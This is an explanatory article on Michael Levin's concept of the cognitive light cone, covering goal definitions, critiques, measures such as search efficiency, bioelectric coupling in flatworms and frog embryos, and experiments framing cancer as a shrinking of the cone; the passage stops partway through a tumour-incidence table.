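# The cognitive light cone: Michael Levin's account of how selves grow and shrink

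## What the cognitive light cone measures

The cognitive light cone, a concept in theoretical biology and cognitive science, is the extent in space and time of the goals that a system can pursue. The biologist Michael Levin proposed it in 2019 as a way to chart very different systems together, from single cells and animals to insect colonies and software. Levin is a professor of biology at Tufts University in Massachusetts and directs the Allen Discovery Center there, according to the biographical note to Levin's *Collective Intelligence of the Agential Material of Life*. Levin's laboratory studies how groups of cells build and repair bodies, often in frog embryos and flatworms. According to Tufts University's *Frequently Asked Questions*, that work is part of a broader inquiry into how minds arise in the physical world and what determines their capabilities.

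### Goals, set points and cells

The cone relies on a deliberately minimal, engineering definition of a goal as any state that a system works to reach and returns to when something disturbs it, whether or not the system is aware of it. The definition starts from homeostasis, which uses feedback to keep a variable, such as body temperature or the acidity inside a cell, within a range that the system can live with. The feedback runs in a cycle called the test-operate-test-exit loop. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 compares the reading with 20 (test), finds a gap and switches on the heater (operate), compares again (test), and switches the heater off once the gap has closed (exit). The 20 degrees is the set point, the value that a feedback system compares with the current state and acts to restore.

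Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, applies the same description to anatomy. If a salamander's leg is cut at any point, the cells regrow what is missing and stop when the leg is complete. Levin treats the complete leg as a set point and calls it the target morphology, the anatomical form that a group of cells builds and restores after damage. No single cell has a property corresponding to the length of a leg, so if the complete leg is a goal at all, it is the group's goal.

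Groups of cells need some way to share information, and Levin's preferred candidate is electrical. Every cell, not just nerve and muscle, maintains a difference in charge between its inside and its outside, called its membrane voltage. This difference is smaller than usual in a depolarized cell and larger than usual in a hyperpolarized one. Channels called gap junctions also connect many neighbouring cells and let ions and small molecules pass between them. Cells that influence one another through membrane voltage and gap junctions form a bioelectric network. Levin holds that such networks merge cells into a larger self, meaning a set of parts that work together toward the same goal, and that cancer reverses this process.

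### The definition and the diagram

In 2019 Levin defined a self by a boundary in space and time, the cognitive light cone. It encloses the events that the system can "measure, model, and try to affect".

The diagram that goes with the definition plots time vertically, with the agent at "now", its remembered past below and its anticipated future above. The horizontal axis shows distance from the agent, with all three dimensions of space folded into one. Each agent is a shape around the centre, broad if its concerns reach far in space and tall if they reach far in time. Levin's figure includes a tick, a dog and a human. A bacterium can also be placed on the diagram using Levin's description in the text of how it swims toward food by comparing what it senses now with what it sensed a moment ago.

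| Agent | Reach in space | Reach into the past | Reach into the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Its immediate surroundings | A brief chemical memory | The next stretch of swimming |
| Tick | Whatever is right next to it | Very little | Very little |
| Dog | Its local vicinity | Considerable | Short of two weeks |
| Human | The planet, sometimes beyond | About a century | Decades |

These shapes are estimates, not measurements. Levin puts events two weeks away beyond a dog's concern in the caption, but events next month in the main text of the same paper. The figures for cells vary even more. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, give an individual cell goals on the scale of microns and minutes, and elsewhere put a cell's influence on its environment at a few millimetres and milliseconds. Goals and influence are different, so these estimates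 don't directly contradict each other, but the second is about a thousand times larger in space and tens of thousands of times shorter in time. A reader who wanted to draw a cell on the chart would have to choose between them. In 2019 Levin listed filling in the diagrams with behavioural data from real organisms and AI agents as future work.

The definition also does not address consciousness. Levin limits the 2019 argument to what an outside observer could establish about a system's functions and behaviour. He closes the paper by speculating, under a heading about what it feels like to be a pancreas, that tissues might have a rudimentary form of experience. The definition does not depend on this speculation, and Levin says the model does not explain why any function comes with experience.

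The name comes from special relativity, where an event's light cone contains everything that could have influenced it or that it could influence, given that nothing travels faster than light. This cone narrows to a point at the present and widens toward the past and future. Its slope depends on the speed of light, so a stone and an astronomer at the same place and moment have the same cone. Levin's cone has roughly the opposite shape. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) describes its area as largest at "now" and fading in both directions, more like a diamond than a cone, because old memories are less reliable and distant predictions less accurate. Its size varies between agents and even within one agent. Levin's example is a person who locks the refrigerator in the evening and hides the key because their horizon will be shorter at midnight. Levin keeps the idea of a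 boundary from physics, and a given system can never have goals that lie beyond it.

The difference in shape affects what the width of an agent's region can mean. In physics, sensing or affecting a distant place takes time. If an agent's region is widest at the present, its width has to mean something like how much of the present world bears on what the agent is trying to do, rather than how far it can sense or act in the strict sense.

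### Four things the boundary could be

Levin's wording has moved towards defining the cone by goals, though not in a straight line. The 2019 paper first refers to what a system can "measure, model, and try to affect", which are three separate abilities. Later in the paper, the boundary encloses events that a system measures and attempts to regulate, with modelling left out. By 2022 Levin was explicit that distances on the chart represent the size of goals, not the range of senses or limbs. Tufts University now defines the cone as the outer boundary of the largest goal a system can work towards. The cone could therefore measure any of four things: what a system can sense, what it can model, what it can affect, or the largest goal it can pursue. These are roughly the same for a tick but differ greatly for other systems.

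If the cone measures what an agent can sense, an astronomer who studies galaxies billions of light years away has a cone that includes those galaxies. If it measures what the agent can model, it may also extend billions of years into their future. If it measures what the agent can affect, it hardly extends beyond the solar system. The original definition joins the three abilities with "and", which would exclude the galaxies. The goal version doesn't clearly settle the matter, because it is not obvious how large the astronomer's goal is. The astronomer is working to produce an accurate catalogue, which fits on a computer in an office but covers a good part of the observable universe. Levin's 2022 wording covers states that agents can "represent or work to change", and the "or" means the galaxies count again. If representing is enough, anyone who has read a book on cosmology has an enormous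 cone. If working to change is required, the size of a goal is the size of the difference that success would make to the world. This second reading seems more useful and closer to the engineering sense of a goal.

The thermostat raises a different problem because it senses the air at one spot on a wall, affects a whole room, and models nothing. Taken strictly, the 2019 wording gives it no cone, while the goal version gives it a very small one, covering one temperature in one room at the present moment. Levin is content to give it a small cone. He argues that full-blown goals, whatever they are, evolved from minimal versions, and that a simple homeostatic circuit is a good candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity.

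The diagram has one time axis for two separate quantities, how far ahead a system looks and how long it keeps at the same task. If a thermostat holds its set point for thirty years, its goal presumably doesn't extend thirty years into the future, since the device never does anything about next week. Yet in 2019 Levin counted this kind of persistence in the case of healthy tissue. Cells keep a body in repair for up to about a century, and Levin assigns their collective activity a time scale to match. His claim about cancer draws on this.

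### Can cones be ranked?

Even a settled definition would not give every agent a single size. A honey bee, for example, navigates over a large area but, according to Pezzulo and Levin, may have little temporal depth. They therefore treat the cone as "a multidimensional construct", which the two-axis picture only approximates. Its dimensions include spatial range, memory, anticipation, the size and complexity of goals, the variety of means available for reaching them, the structure of the problems involved, and the range of other beings the agent takes into account. These dimensions are related but need not vary together.

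This is surely a better description of bees, but it makes it harder to say that one cone is larger than another. Pezzulo and Levin still compare cones this way, writing that, as a first approximation, agents with more extended cones can solve harder problems. With several dimensions, one cone is plainly larger than another only if it is at least as large in every dimension and larger in at least one. A human's cone is larger than a bacterium's by this test, and much of the original account still holds, but many other pairs of cones can't be ranked.

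One could restore an order by multiplying the dimensions together, but the result depends on how many spatial dimensions are counted. Suppose a bee pursues goals up to 5 kilometres away and one hour ahead, while a sedentary animal pursues goals up to 10 metres away and 30 days (720 hours) ahead. Multiplying distance in kilometres by time in hours gives the bee 5 and the sedentary animal 7.2. Multiplying the square of the distance by time, on the ground that animals live on surfaces, gives the bee 25 and the sedentary animal 0.072. Treating space as a single axis is convenient for drawing the cone, but it can change the ranking, and neither biology nor the definition requires it.

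Some of the added dimensions also change what the cone measures. Variety of means, for example, concerns how well a system reaches its goals rather than their size. Tufts University treats competence and goal size separately, defining a self by the space in which it operates, a cone that gives the size of its goals, and a set of processes that let it navigate with some competence. The 2026 list includes part of that competence in the cone.

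### Who says what the goal is?

The discussion so far has assumed that systems have goals of a definite size, but critics of this line of research deny that one can simply read those goals off. A ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl and returns there if pushed, so an observer could describe the bottom as its goal. With a little ingenuity, the observer could find goals in nearly anything, and a cone would then reflect the observer's habits of description. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) discusses two philosophers who raise related objections. Fred Adams argues that words such as "memory" and "decision-making" change their meaning when biologists apply them to cells, because genuine cognition requires representations, which can be false. Carrie Figdor objects to applying such terms across species without considering the evolutionary history of the structures involved.

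Levin accepts that attributions of goals depend on an observer. He takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behaviour. For Levin, the test of an attribution is whether it helps someone predict or control the system. Supposing that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold doesn't help anyone predict what it will do or build a better one, because thermodynamics is enough for both. But Newton's laws are not enough to predict where a live mouse at the top of a hill will go. And if you want a pigeon to distinguish videos of dance from videos of martial arts, you could in principle control its neurons one by one, but you can also just train it, because a pigeon really is the sort of system that learns from reward.

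Levin generalises this into a scale of interventions. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires rebuilding it. Changing what a thermostat does requires only a new set point, which someone can choose without understanding the wiring. Animals can be trained, and humans can be persuaded by argument. The right level for a system is the one that gives the most prediction and control for the least knowledge and effort, and experiments are needed to find it.

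This is a fairly strong reply to the charge that anything goes. It rules out the thermos, and it would also rule out the ball in the bowl, because the laws of motion already predict everything that the supposed goal predicts. It helps less with the cone, which requires knowing how large a goal is as well as whether it exists. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient might have the goal of a rising concentration at its surface, of reaching the sugar, or of keeping its lineage alive. Under ordinary conditions, all three predict the same swimming. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to interfere, for instance by raising the sugar concentration around the cell while moving the source away, and see which change the bacterium corrects for. An experimenter might map a cone this way, introducing disturbances at increasing distances and delays until the system stops compensating. Levin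 says that experiments should identify set points and their boundaries at each level of a system, and adds that this is far from trivial.

### Temporal thickness and search efficiency

Two related proposals are attempts to make parts of this idea more precise. Their examples come mainly from nature; researchers have developed other measures of goal-directedness for AI.

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, complain that Levin's conception of goal-directedness is "monolithic", a single continuum with no way to tell one kind of goal-directed system from another. Their criterion is the temporal thickness, or depth, of a system's generative model, which is a probabilistic mapping from hidden causes in the world to the observations they produce. The framework is Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes self-organising systems as minimising a quantity F:

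F = −log P(o|m) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o,m)]

The first term is surprise, a number that grows as the observation o becomes less probable under the model m. The second is the gap between the system's working estimate Q of the hidden states s and the estimate that exact probability theory would give. Since the gap is never negative, F is at least as large as the surprise, so lowering F limits how large the surprise can be.

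This formula concerns only the current observation. Beni and Friston argue that it applies to a cup of tea cooling to room temperature and to evolution by natural selection. A person who adds cold milk to the tea also compares what would happen with and without the milk. A system that makes such comparisons minimises *expected* free energy, a related quantity that it estimates for the future observations each course of action would bring. Only such systems have the agency that Beni and Friston associate with planning.

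Thickness resembles the cone's time axis with space left out, but it is stricter because the future counts only as far as the system models the consequences of its own possible actions. Thirty years of reliable service therefore add nothing to a thermostat's score. This distinguishes looking ahead from merely persisting. Applying the measure requires showing that the system contains a model of the required depth, and Beni and Friston give no figure for any organism.

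Chis-Ciure and Levin do produce figures, for something else. Their search efficiency, K, compares an agent with a random search of the same space of possibilities:

K = log₁₀(cost of random search ÷ cost of the agent's search)

If a random search needs a million steps to solve a problem and an agent needs a thousand, the ratio is a thousand and K is 3. An agent that does no better than chance scores 0, and each additional point means a tenfold reduction in steps.

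Chis-Ciure and Levin's simplest case is an amoeba crawling 100 micrometres toward a chemical signal. Random wandering would take about 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to cover the distance, and the amoeba takes about 100, so K is roughly 2.2 to 2.3. Another case is a flatworm in a barium solution. Barium destroys the worm's head, and within 37 days the worm grows a new one that tolerates barium. They suppose that this requires the right change in ten genes out of about 2,700 whose activity differs in the new heads. Trying every set of ten at random, with 100,000 stem cells each testing one set per division, would take around 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, so K is about 21.

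Chis-Ciure and Levin stress that K is only as good as the random search used for comparison. If five of the flatworm's genes had to change instead of ten, the same arithmetic would give a K between 8 and 9, a drop of more than twelve orders of magnitude, even though the worm did nothing different. The amoeba's score is much less sensitive to such assumptions because its random baseline comes from the measured motion of real cells. Using a different formula for the wandering time lowers the score only to about 1.9 or 2.

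K measures skill, not reach, so even a perfectly reliable value would not give the size of a cone. A microbe that finds food a millimetre away and a government that completes a canal in forty years could both score 3. Chis-Ciure and Levin record reach separately as a horizon, H, the number of steps that a system looks ahead. H is about 1 for the amoeba, with steps of 0.3 seconds, and about 22,000 for the flatworm, with steps of one second. H is much closer than K to the cone's time axis. However, they derive the flatworm's value from the roughly six hours that its stem cells spend in one phase of the division cycle, which does not by itself show that anything in the worm anticipates six hours ahead. They describe such estimates as educated guesses.

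The distinction between skill and reach also raises the question of whether the cone includes goals that a system can pursue but not reliably achieve. Pezzulo and Levin illustrate the human cone with a person who works to stabilise world food prices over the coming century. Suppose that this person's efforts do no better than chance, so that K is 0. Pezzulo and Levin define the cone by the largest goal that a system can represent and pursue, so the person's cone still spans the planet and a hundred years. Chis-Ciure and Levin define it by the goal state that a system can *reliably achieve* despite obstacles, which would exclude stable food prices.

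## How cells join into a larger self

An animal's cone is far larger than that of any of its cells, even though the animal acts only through them. Levin explains the difference with a sequence in which a simple feedback loop gains a memory, then neighbours, and finally a set point for the whole group. Much of this sequence is a hypothesis about evolution, and some steps have better experimental support than others.

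### From one loop to a network

The sequence begins with a single cell that keeps a property such as its acidity steady and responds only to current conditions in its immediate surroundings.

In the next step, as Levin described it in 2019, evolution adds chemical reactions between the sensor and the response. These delay the response, so the cell's behaviour depends partly on an earlier reading. Feedback among the reactions can also keep a state going after the stimulus has ended. The delay and feedback give the cell a minimal memory, which allows a minimal kind of anticipation, like that of the bacterium swimming toward food. Levin thinks the earliest memories were very direct. For example, slime moulds that learn to cross a salty bridge for a reward store the salt itself in their bodies. In more complex organisms, the memory is an internal setting several chemical steps removed from what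 it records.

The cell then couples to its neighbours. Suppose ten cells lie in a row and something injures the first. Without coupling, the tenth cell may not respond until the damage reaches it. If gap junctions connect the row, a change in the first cell's voltage or calcium level can spread from cell to cell, and the tenth can respond to an event nine cells away. The signal takes time to travel and each cell modifies it, so the tenth cell receives an altered signal of a slightly earlier event. Levin argues that coupling therefore extends a cell's reach in time as well as in space.

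Coupling also lets cells store patterns that a single cell can't. A cell has roughly one membrane voltage, which can't specify a pattern running from head to tail. A network of cells can have a stable voltage pattern that interactions between the cells restore after a disturbance. In 2022, Levin compared this to artificial neural networks that complete a stored pattern from a fragment. In his account, all three parts of the homeostatic loop grow together. The group measures a larger region, compares it with a more complex set point, and acts on a larger scale.

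In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin (2023) gives the example of a rat that learns to press a lever for food. Skin cells in its paw touch the lever, and cells in its gut absorb the food. No cell does both, so the association between the lever and the food belongs to the rat as a whole rather than to any of its cells.

### Signals with no return address

Gap junctions also matter to Levin because the signals that pass through them carry no trace of which cell they came from. A hormone binds to a receptor on a cell's surface, so the cell can process it differently from its own internal signals. But calcium that enters through a gap junction is identical to calcium the cell released itself. If an injury causes a calcium spike in one cell and the spike spreads to a neighbour, the neighbour reacts as though it had been injured. Levin calls this a kind of false memory for the neighbour but a true memory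 for the network, since the injury did happen to one of its members. As such signals mix, the cells' separate histories become harder to tell apart, and Levin thinks this makes it easier for them to work toward a common goal.

Cells need more than shared information to have a common goal. They also need a shared set point, or at least something that keeps them from interfering with one another. Two thermostats connected to the same sensor get the same readings, but if one heats the room to 22 degrees and the other cools it to 18, they will work against each other indefinitely.

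Levin's reason is that coupled cells can't cheat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Levin adds the options of merging and splitting. Once two cells merge, anything one does to the other soon comes back through the gap junction between them, so defecting no longer gives either an advantage. This seems right for effects that travel through gap junctions, but Levin's word "impossible" is too strong. A cell that takes more than its share of oxygen from the surrounding fluid harms its neighbours, and that harm doesn't return to it through a gap junction.

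### Infotaxis and selfishness

Levin proposes that cells connect because of infotaxis, a drive to gather information that makes the future easier to predict. Each connection extends what a cell can detect, so a cell with this drive ends up in a network and becomes part of something with larger goals. Levin also adopts an earlier proposal that a cell can make its environment predictable by surrounding itself with its own offspring, because nothing is less surprising to a cell than a copy of itself. These two motives can conflict, since a neighbour that is easy to predict provides little new information. None of the animal experiments described below measures infotaxis.

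Infotaxis explains cooperation without requiring any cell to become altruistic. Levin says that cells in a healthy body are exactly as selfish as free-living cells or cancer cells, but serve a larger self. This is partly a matter of definition. If a cell's self is whatever structure it works to maintain, a skin cell that dies on schedule to keep the skin intact is selfish, and so is one that does not die. No observation could show that either is more selfish. The testable claim is that changing the connections between cells changes which structure they maintain.

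A larger self needs its cells to share selectively. Cells that share too little remain separate, while those that share too much become what Levin calls a "homogenous soup" without distinct parts. For example, if every gap junction let voltages equalise completely, a head-to-tail voltage pattern would disappear, along with any set point stored in it. Gap junctions are suited to selective sharing because they can open or close in response to voltage. Levin doesn't say how much sharing is enough, and the amount presumably varies between tissues.

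### Boundaries inside boundaries

Pezzulo and Levin describe selves within selves using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a statistical boundary between a system and its surroundings, made up of sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the system, and active states, through which the system affects its surroundings. If i stands for the internal states, e for the external states and b for the blanket, then:

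P(i, e | b) = P(i | b) × P(e | b)

Once you know the state of the blanket, you can't learn anything more about the inside by studying the outside. A cell's blanket includes its receptors and whatever it uses to act on its surroundings. Blankets can also be nested. When a group of cells has its own blanket, some cells sense the group's surroundings, some act on them, and others are internal. In these terms, a gap junction makes the boundary between two cells leakier but leaves the boundary around the group in place.

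Pezzulo and Levin suggest that a blanket gives a statistical measure of the scale of a self, but the equation has no term for goals. A stone's surface also roughly separates its interior from the weather, and a stone inside a box has one boundary nested inside another. Nesting therefore doesn't show that the larger unit has wider agency. Pezzulo and Levin caution that biology does not always move toward larger-scale integration or wider control. Groups can produce conflict, rigidity and collective failure, and cones can shrink, fragment or become incompatible with one another.

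### Faces, tubules and heads

Levin's main evidence for group-level set points comes from animals that build normal structures under abnormal conditions. When a tadpole becomes a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws move into new positions. If each organ moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, an organ that started in the wrong place would finish in the wrong place. Levin and colleagues tested this by producing tadpoles with displaced facial organs. The organs took unusual paths, sometimes overshooting and coming back, and most of the tadpoles became largely normal frogs. This rules out a fixed set of movements, although it doesn't show how the tissue detects that an organ is out of place.

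In cross-section, a newt's kidney tubule normally has 8 to 10 cells around a central channel. Newts with extra copies of their genome have larger cells, and fewer of them form each tubule. When the cells are extremely large, a single cell bends around itself and leaves a channel of the usual size. *Darwin's agential materials* describes this as an example of "downward causation", in which a large-scale anatomical goal determines which molecular mechanism the tissue uses. But the result complicates the claim that only groups hold anatomical set points. If one cell can form a ring of the right size, the size can't depend on communication among the 8 to 10 cells that normally form it. Cells further along the tubule might still contribute, or each cell might respond directly to the width of the channel.

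The flatworm experiments come closest to changing a set point directly. In a 2010 study, Oviedo, Levin and colleagues cut off the worms' tails and part of their bodies, and in some worms also cut the nerve cords. They briefly placed the worms in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, then let them regenerate in ordinary water. Many worms grew a second head, and some a third. When researchers later cut two-headed worms again in plain water, the pieces kept regenerating two heads over multiple rounds, although nobody had edited their genes. A different bioelectric treatment can restore the one-headed form.

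A normal worm is depolarized at the head end. In 2022, Levin described how researchers can use drugs that act on ion channels to depolarize both ends of a worm that still has one head and normal gene activity. The worm keeps its normal anatomy until someone cuts it, and then it regenerates with two heads. So the voltage pattern doesn't merely reflect the worm's current shape. The later rounds of cutting are weaker evidence that voltage stores the body plan, because a two-headed worm already has two brains and an unusual anatomy, which could carry the information instead.

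### A simulated tissue

In 2019 Levin asked whether a computer model could show cells with small goals evolving a larger one together. Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues, including Levin, built such a model in *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* (2023). Its task was the French flag problem, a classic puzzle in developmental biology about how identical cells take on different roles according to their position. A sheet of cells, all blue at the start, had to form a blue, a white and a red stripe. Each cell's colour depended on its level of a signalling chemical: red below 5 units, white from 5 to 10, and blue above 10.

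Every cell ran the same small neural network, which controlled its gap junctions on four sides and how much of the signalling chemical it passed on. The network could also send a "stress" chemical and another that reduced stress, neither of which had any built-in effect on colour. Cells started with 70 units of energy, lost 0.8 at each step, and gained energy in proportion to how closely their stripe matched the flag. A cell that gained none would run out by step 88. An evolutionary algorithm ran for 250 generations of 350 candidates, scoring each candidate by the percentage of cells with the right colour during 100 steps of development.

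The tissue that the researchers studied most closely averaged 94.4% correct over 20 runs, up from about a third at the start. With stress held at zero, its average fell to 67.3%. The tissue could also repair some damage, although evolution had not selected for this ability. When the researchers turned two columns of the red stripe white at step 110, the tissue repaired the stripe within 10 steps. It couldn't recover when they turned the whole stripe white, and it died by step 200.

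The result for stress doesn't generalise well. Pio-Lopez and colleagues examined ten evolved tissues that scored above 90%, and only the one featured in the main experiments depended on stress to survive. Three of the ten did better without it. When the researchers changed the target pattern halfway through development, the stress-dependent tissue scored 89.2% and the other nine averaged 73%. Because only one tissue in this comparison depended on stress, it is weak evidence that stress helps with adaptation in general.

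A larger problem is that the design gives the cells much of the goal they are supposed to develop. Their energy depends on how closely their stripe matches the flag, and one of the network's 11 inputs is the percentage by which a cell's group differs from the target size of a stripe. In Levin's account, coupling lets a group measure something no cell can measure alone, but here the program makes the measurement and gives it to every cell. The simulation shows that evolution can find local rules that use this information to build and repair a pattern, but it doesn't show metabolic goals growing into anatomical ones unaided. It also doesn't test why cells would join together, since they begin side by side on a grid and nothing rewards them for gathering information.

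The simulated tissue sometimes reorganised itself long after its pattern had settled, so the researchers looked for something similar in flatworms. They used a drug to produce 181 headless worms and watched them until they died. With no further injury, 22% changed shape four weeks or more after being cut, and some began growing heads as late as 18 weeks. About 24 worms regained a normal one-headed body. These late changes resemble those in the simulation, but the researchers don't know what triggers them in the worms, so the cause may be different.

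### A goal or just a stable state?

A more modest account, in terms of dynamical systems, also fits all of these results. A dynamical system is one whose current state determines how it changes next, perhaps with some randomness, and an attractor is a state or pattern that it settles into from a range of starting points. A regenerating limb can then be described as a system settling into an attractor, without mentioning selves. Levin would partly agree, since he says that one can model goals as attractors, but this leaves open what calling the group of cells a self adds.

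Robustness doesn't settle whether a group of cells forms a self, since a ball in a bowl also takes different paths to the bottom and overshoots it before coming to rest. Basanta, Miodownik and Baum (2008), in *The Evolution of Robust Development and Homeostasis in Artificial Organisms*, evolved digital organisms from simple cellular rules and found that several types recovered quickly from wounds, a recovery that can also be explained without a self.

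The two-headed flatworms are better evidence for goals, because researchers changed what the tissue builds without replacing the machinery that builds it, much like turning a thermostat's dial. But a lasting change doesn't require a goal, since a light switch also stays in whichever position someone leaves it. Some worms look normal after researchers disrupt their gap junctions, yet their pieces regenerate unpredictably with one head or two. A system balanced between two attractors would behave this way, whereas to explain it with goals, we would have to call the worm's goal undecided. The headless worms are also hard to explain with goals, because if one head is the set point, 78% of them never corrected the error. One could reply that the drug changed the set point, or that the worms lacked the means to reach it, but without independent evidence for either, the goal would fit almost any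 outcome.

Unlike a ball in a bowl, the tissue simulated by Pio-Lopez and colleagues sometimes moved away from the flag before returning. They interpret this as a form of delayed gratification. However, the tissue's average score was 87.7% in runs of 1,000 steps, lower than the 94.4% it reached during development. The detours don't seem to have improved the score on average, so they look more like instability followed by repair.

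Training would be a better test. Levin predicted in 2022 that tissues could learn to build particular shapes through rewards and punishments, and said his laboratory was working on this. If it succeeded, treating the tissue as a learner would give researchers a kind of control that isn't obvious from the attractor description. So far, the experiments support group-level set points in the engineering sense. That is enough for a self by Levin's definition, though the word usually implies much more.

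### From flatworms to minds

Using flatworms to learn about cognition also requires a way to connect the worms to cognition. In *Looking for keys in model organisms*, Rorot (2026) examines how researchers connect an experimental organism to their target, the thing they want to understand. They need an interpretation of what the organism's features represent and a key that translates those features to the target, like the legend on a map. Some keys are simple, such as multiplying a rat's dose of a drug per kilogram by about 0.16 to estimate a safe human dose.

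No comparable rule translates a flatworm's voltage pattern into a statement about memory. Rorot says Levin's group works with "sketches" of an interpretation and a key, meaning incomplete mappings that guide research before anyone can fully justify them. The group treats electrical activity in cells as information and then matches agents at one scale with agents at another, partly because of the experiments and partly by stipulation.

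Much of this reasoning uses what is known about nervous systems to interpret worm tissue. Ion channels help brains process information, so similar channels in other tissues suggest a similar function. Rorot warns that this can become circular. If researchers attribute memory to flatworm tissue because it resembles a brain, they can't then use the tissue as independent evidence about memory in brains.

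Rorot considers the flatworm case stronger than similar claims about plants, because researchers can intervene and see whether the body changes. But interventions can mislead if researchers assign a function to one structure and overlook what else it does. Rorot notes that this work tends to separate signalling from metabolism, although the two are closely linked. Gap junctions, for example, carry small molecules as well as electrical current. Blocking them can't by itself show that voltage caused the second head, which is why the experiments that target ion channels matter.

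Rorot still doesn't reject the approach, and argues that flatworms could be useful to neuroscience whether or not their cells count as cognitive. Rorot compares them to fruit flies, which don't develop Parkinson's disease in the wild. Scientists still learn about the disease by inducing similar symptoms in the flies.

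## Cancer as a shrinking of the cone, and the tumour experiments

If gap junctions join cells into a larger self, a cell that loses its connections should become a small self again. Levin proposed in 2019 that this happens in cancer, and that the change is reversible. The claim has a spatial part and a temporal part.

When a cell's gap junctions close, it can no longer detect or influence distant events by that route. In Levin's account, the cell then goes from maintaining a whole organ or body to maintaining only itself, and the rest of the body becomes its environment, a source of food and space. The cell multiplies as much as it can and moves to wherever conditions suit it. The change can also stop partway. Tumours called teratomas contain teeth, hair and muscle but don't form a working embryo, so Levin places their level of organization between a cell's and an organ's.

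On time, Levin contrasts the century for which cells can keep a body in repair with the year in which a cancer may kill its host and itself. This is the weaker half of the claim, because it relies on how long something lasts rather than how far ahead it looks. Levin mentions as an exception the rare tumours that pass from one animal to another and so can outlive their hosts. If duration set the size of a cone, such a tumour could reach further in time than the healthy body it came from.

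If cancer begins when cells disconnect from an electrical network, their voltage should change before a tumour is visible. Disrupting the network should make cells with undamaged genes behave like cancer cells, and restoring normal signals should make cells behave normally even when they carry a cancer-causing gene. Levin's laboratory has tested all three predictions in embryos and tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus laevis*.

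### Voltage as an early sign

When researchers inject a frog embryo with RNA for a human cancer gene, the embryo may grow lumps of disorganized tissue that divide quickly, attract blood vessels and provoke an immune response. The cells in these lumps are depolarized, and a voltage-sensitive dye can reveal depolarized patches before the lumps are visible.

The dye is a fairly weak predictor of tumours, however. In *Cancer*, a review of research on membrane voltage in tumours, Desoyer, Šupe and colleagues (2026) report an average sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 81%. If 35 of 100 embryos were going to develop tumours, the dye would identify about 17 of them and miss 18, and it would wrongly flag about 12 of the 65 healthy embryos. These results support the prediction that voltage can change early, but the dye missed about half of the tumours.

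### Pigment cells that behave like melanoma

To test the second prediction, researchers depolarized a small group of "instructor" cells in frog embryos without damaging the embryos' DNA or adding a cancer gene. As McMillen, Oudin and colleagues (2021) describe in *Beyond Neurons*, genetically normal pigment cells then multiplied far too much and invaded blood vessels and the brain. Depolarizing instructor cells in the head was enough to affect pigment cells in the tail. Hyperpolarizing cells on one side of the body prevented the change on the other.

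These experiments show that cells can start behaving like cancer without genetic damage. They give less support to the idea that isolation is the cause. The researchers changed the voltage of the instructor cells, and the pigment cells responded from a distance, so some signal must have reached them. Levin also reports that chance determined which tadpoles were affected, but that all the pigment cells in a given tadpole switched together. He cites this as an example of cells deciding as a group, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each cell has left the group and become an individual.

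### Suppressing tumours with light

In *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016) tested whether a change in voltage could override a cancer gene. They used optogenetics, which means adding light-sensitive proteins to cells and switching them on with light. They injected one cell of each 16-cell frog embryo with RNA for a mutant form of KRAS, a gene involved in many human cancers, and RNA for one of two light-sensitive proteins. One protein, Arch, pumps protons out of the cell. The other, a variant of channelrhodopsin-2, opens a channel that lets positive ions leak out. Both hyperpolarize frog embryo cells.

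The embryos received 24 hours of light, starting four hours after the injection. Compared with embryos given the same RNA but no light, 32% fewer developed growths with Arch and 31% fewer with channelrhodopsin. In another experiment, the researchers turned on the light only after growths had formed, and 31% more embryos returned to normal than in the unlit group. Two muscle genes that were overactive in tadpoles with tumours also returned to their usual levels. Three drugs developed for human cancers made no difference, although the researchers tested each at only one concentration and say another regimen might work.

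The size of these effects is unclear because the article's text gives neither the number of embryos nor the proportion that developed growths without light. "32% fewer embryos" sounds like a relative reduction, but the same laboratory had earlier written percentage-point differences as percentages. If 35% of unlit embryos developed growths, as in that earlier work, a relative reduction of 32% would leave 24% with growths, while a drop of 32 percentage points would leave 3%.

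Two proteins that move ions in different ways had nearly the same effect, which suggests that voltage itself matters. But the cells contained injected RNA, which breaks down over time, rather than a permanent mutation that their descendants would inherit. The unlit embryos received the same RNA, so its breakdown doesn't explain the difference between the groups. Still, using RNA makes the experiment weaker evidence that voltage could control an established human cancer.

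In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, Levin (2024) points to flatworms as a natural case of tissue staying orderly despite genetic damage. Their genomes have accumulated mutations over about 400 million years of asexual reproduction, and their bodies are full of dividing stem cells, yet they resist cancer. This fits his account, though they might have other defences.

### Blocking gap junctions lowered tumour incidence

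Unlike these experiments, *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* (Chernet, Fields and Levin, 2015) directly tested what happens when cells lose their gap junctions. The results contradict the simplest version of the isolation account.

They first checked whether KRAS tumours were cut off from the body. Along with the KRAS RNA, they injected two dyes, one small enough to pass through gap junctions and one too large. In all five embryos tested, the small dye spread from the tumour into the surrounding tissue, so the tumours were still coupled to their hosts.

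The researchers then used a protein called H7 to block gap junctions in different parts of the embryo. At the two-cell stage, they injected H7 into one cell to affect one side of the body or into both cells to affect both sides. At the 16-cell stage, they injected KRAS into a single cell.

| Where H7 blocked gap junctions | Change in tumour incidence | Approximate incidence | Incidence in the researchers' model |
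|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | None | 35% | 35% (starting point) |
| Same side as KRAS | 6.6 points lower | 28% | 28% |
| Both sides | 5.8 points lower | 29% | 28% |
| Opposite side | 15.8 points lower | 19% | 17.5% |

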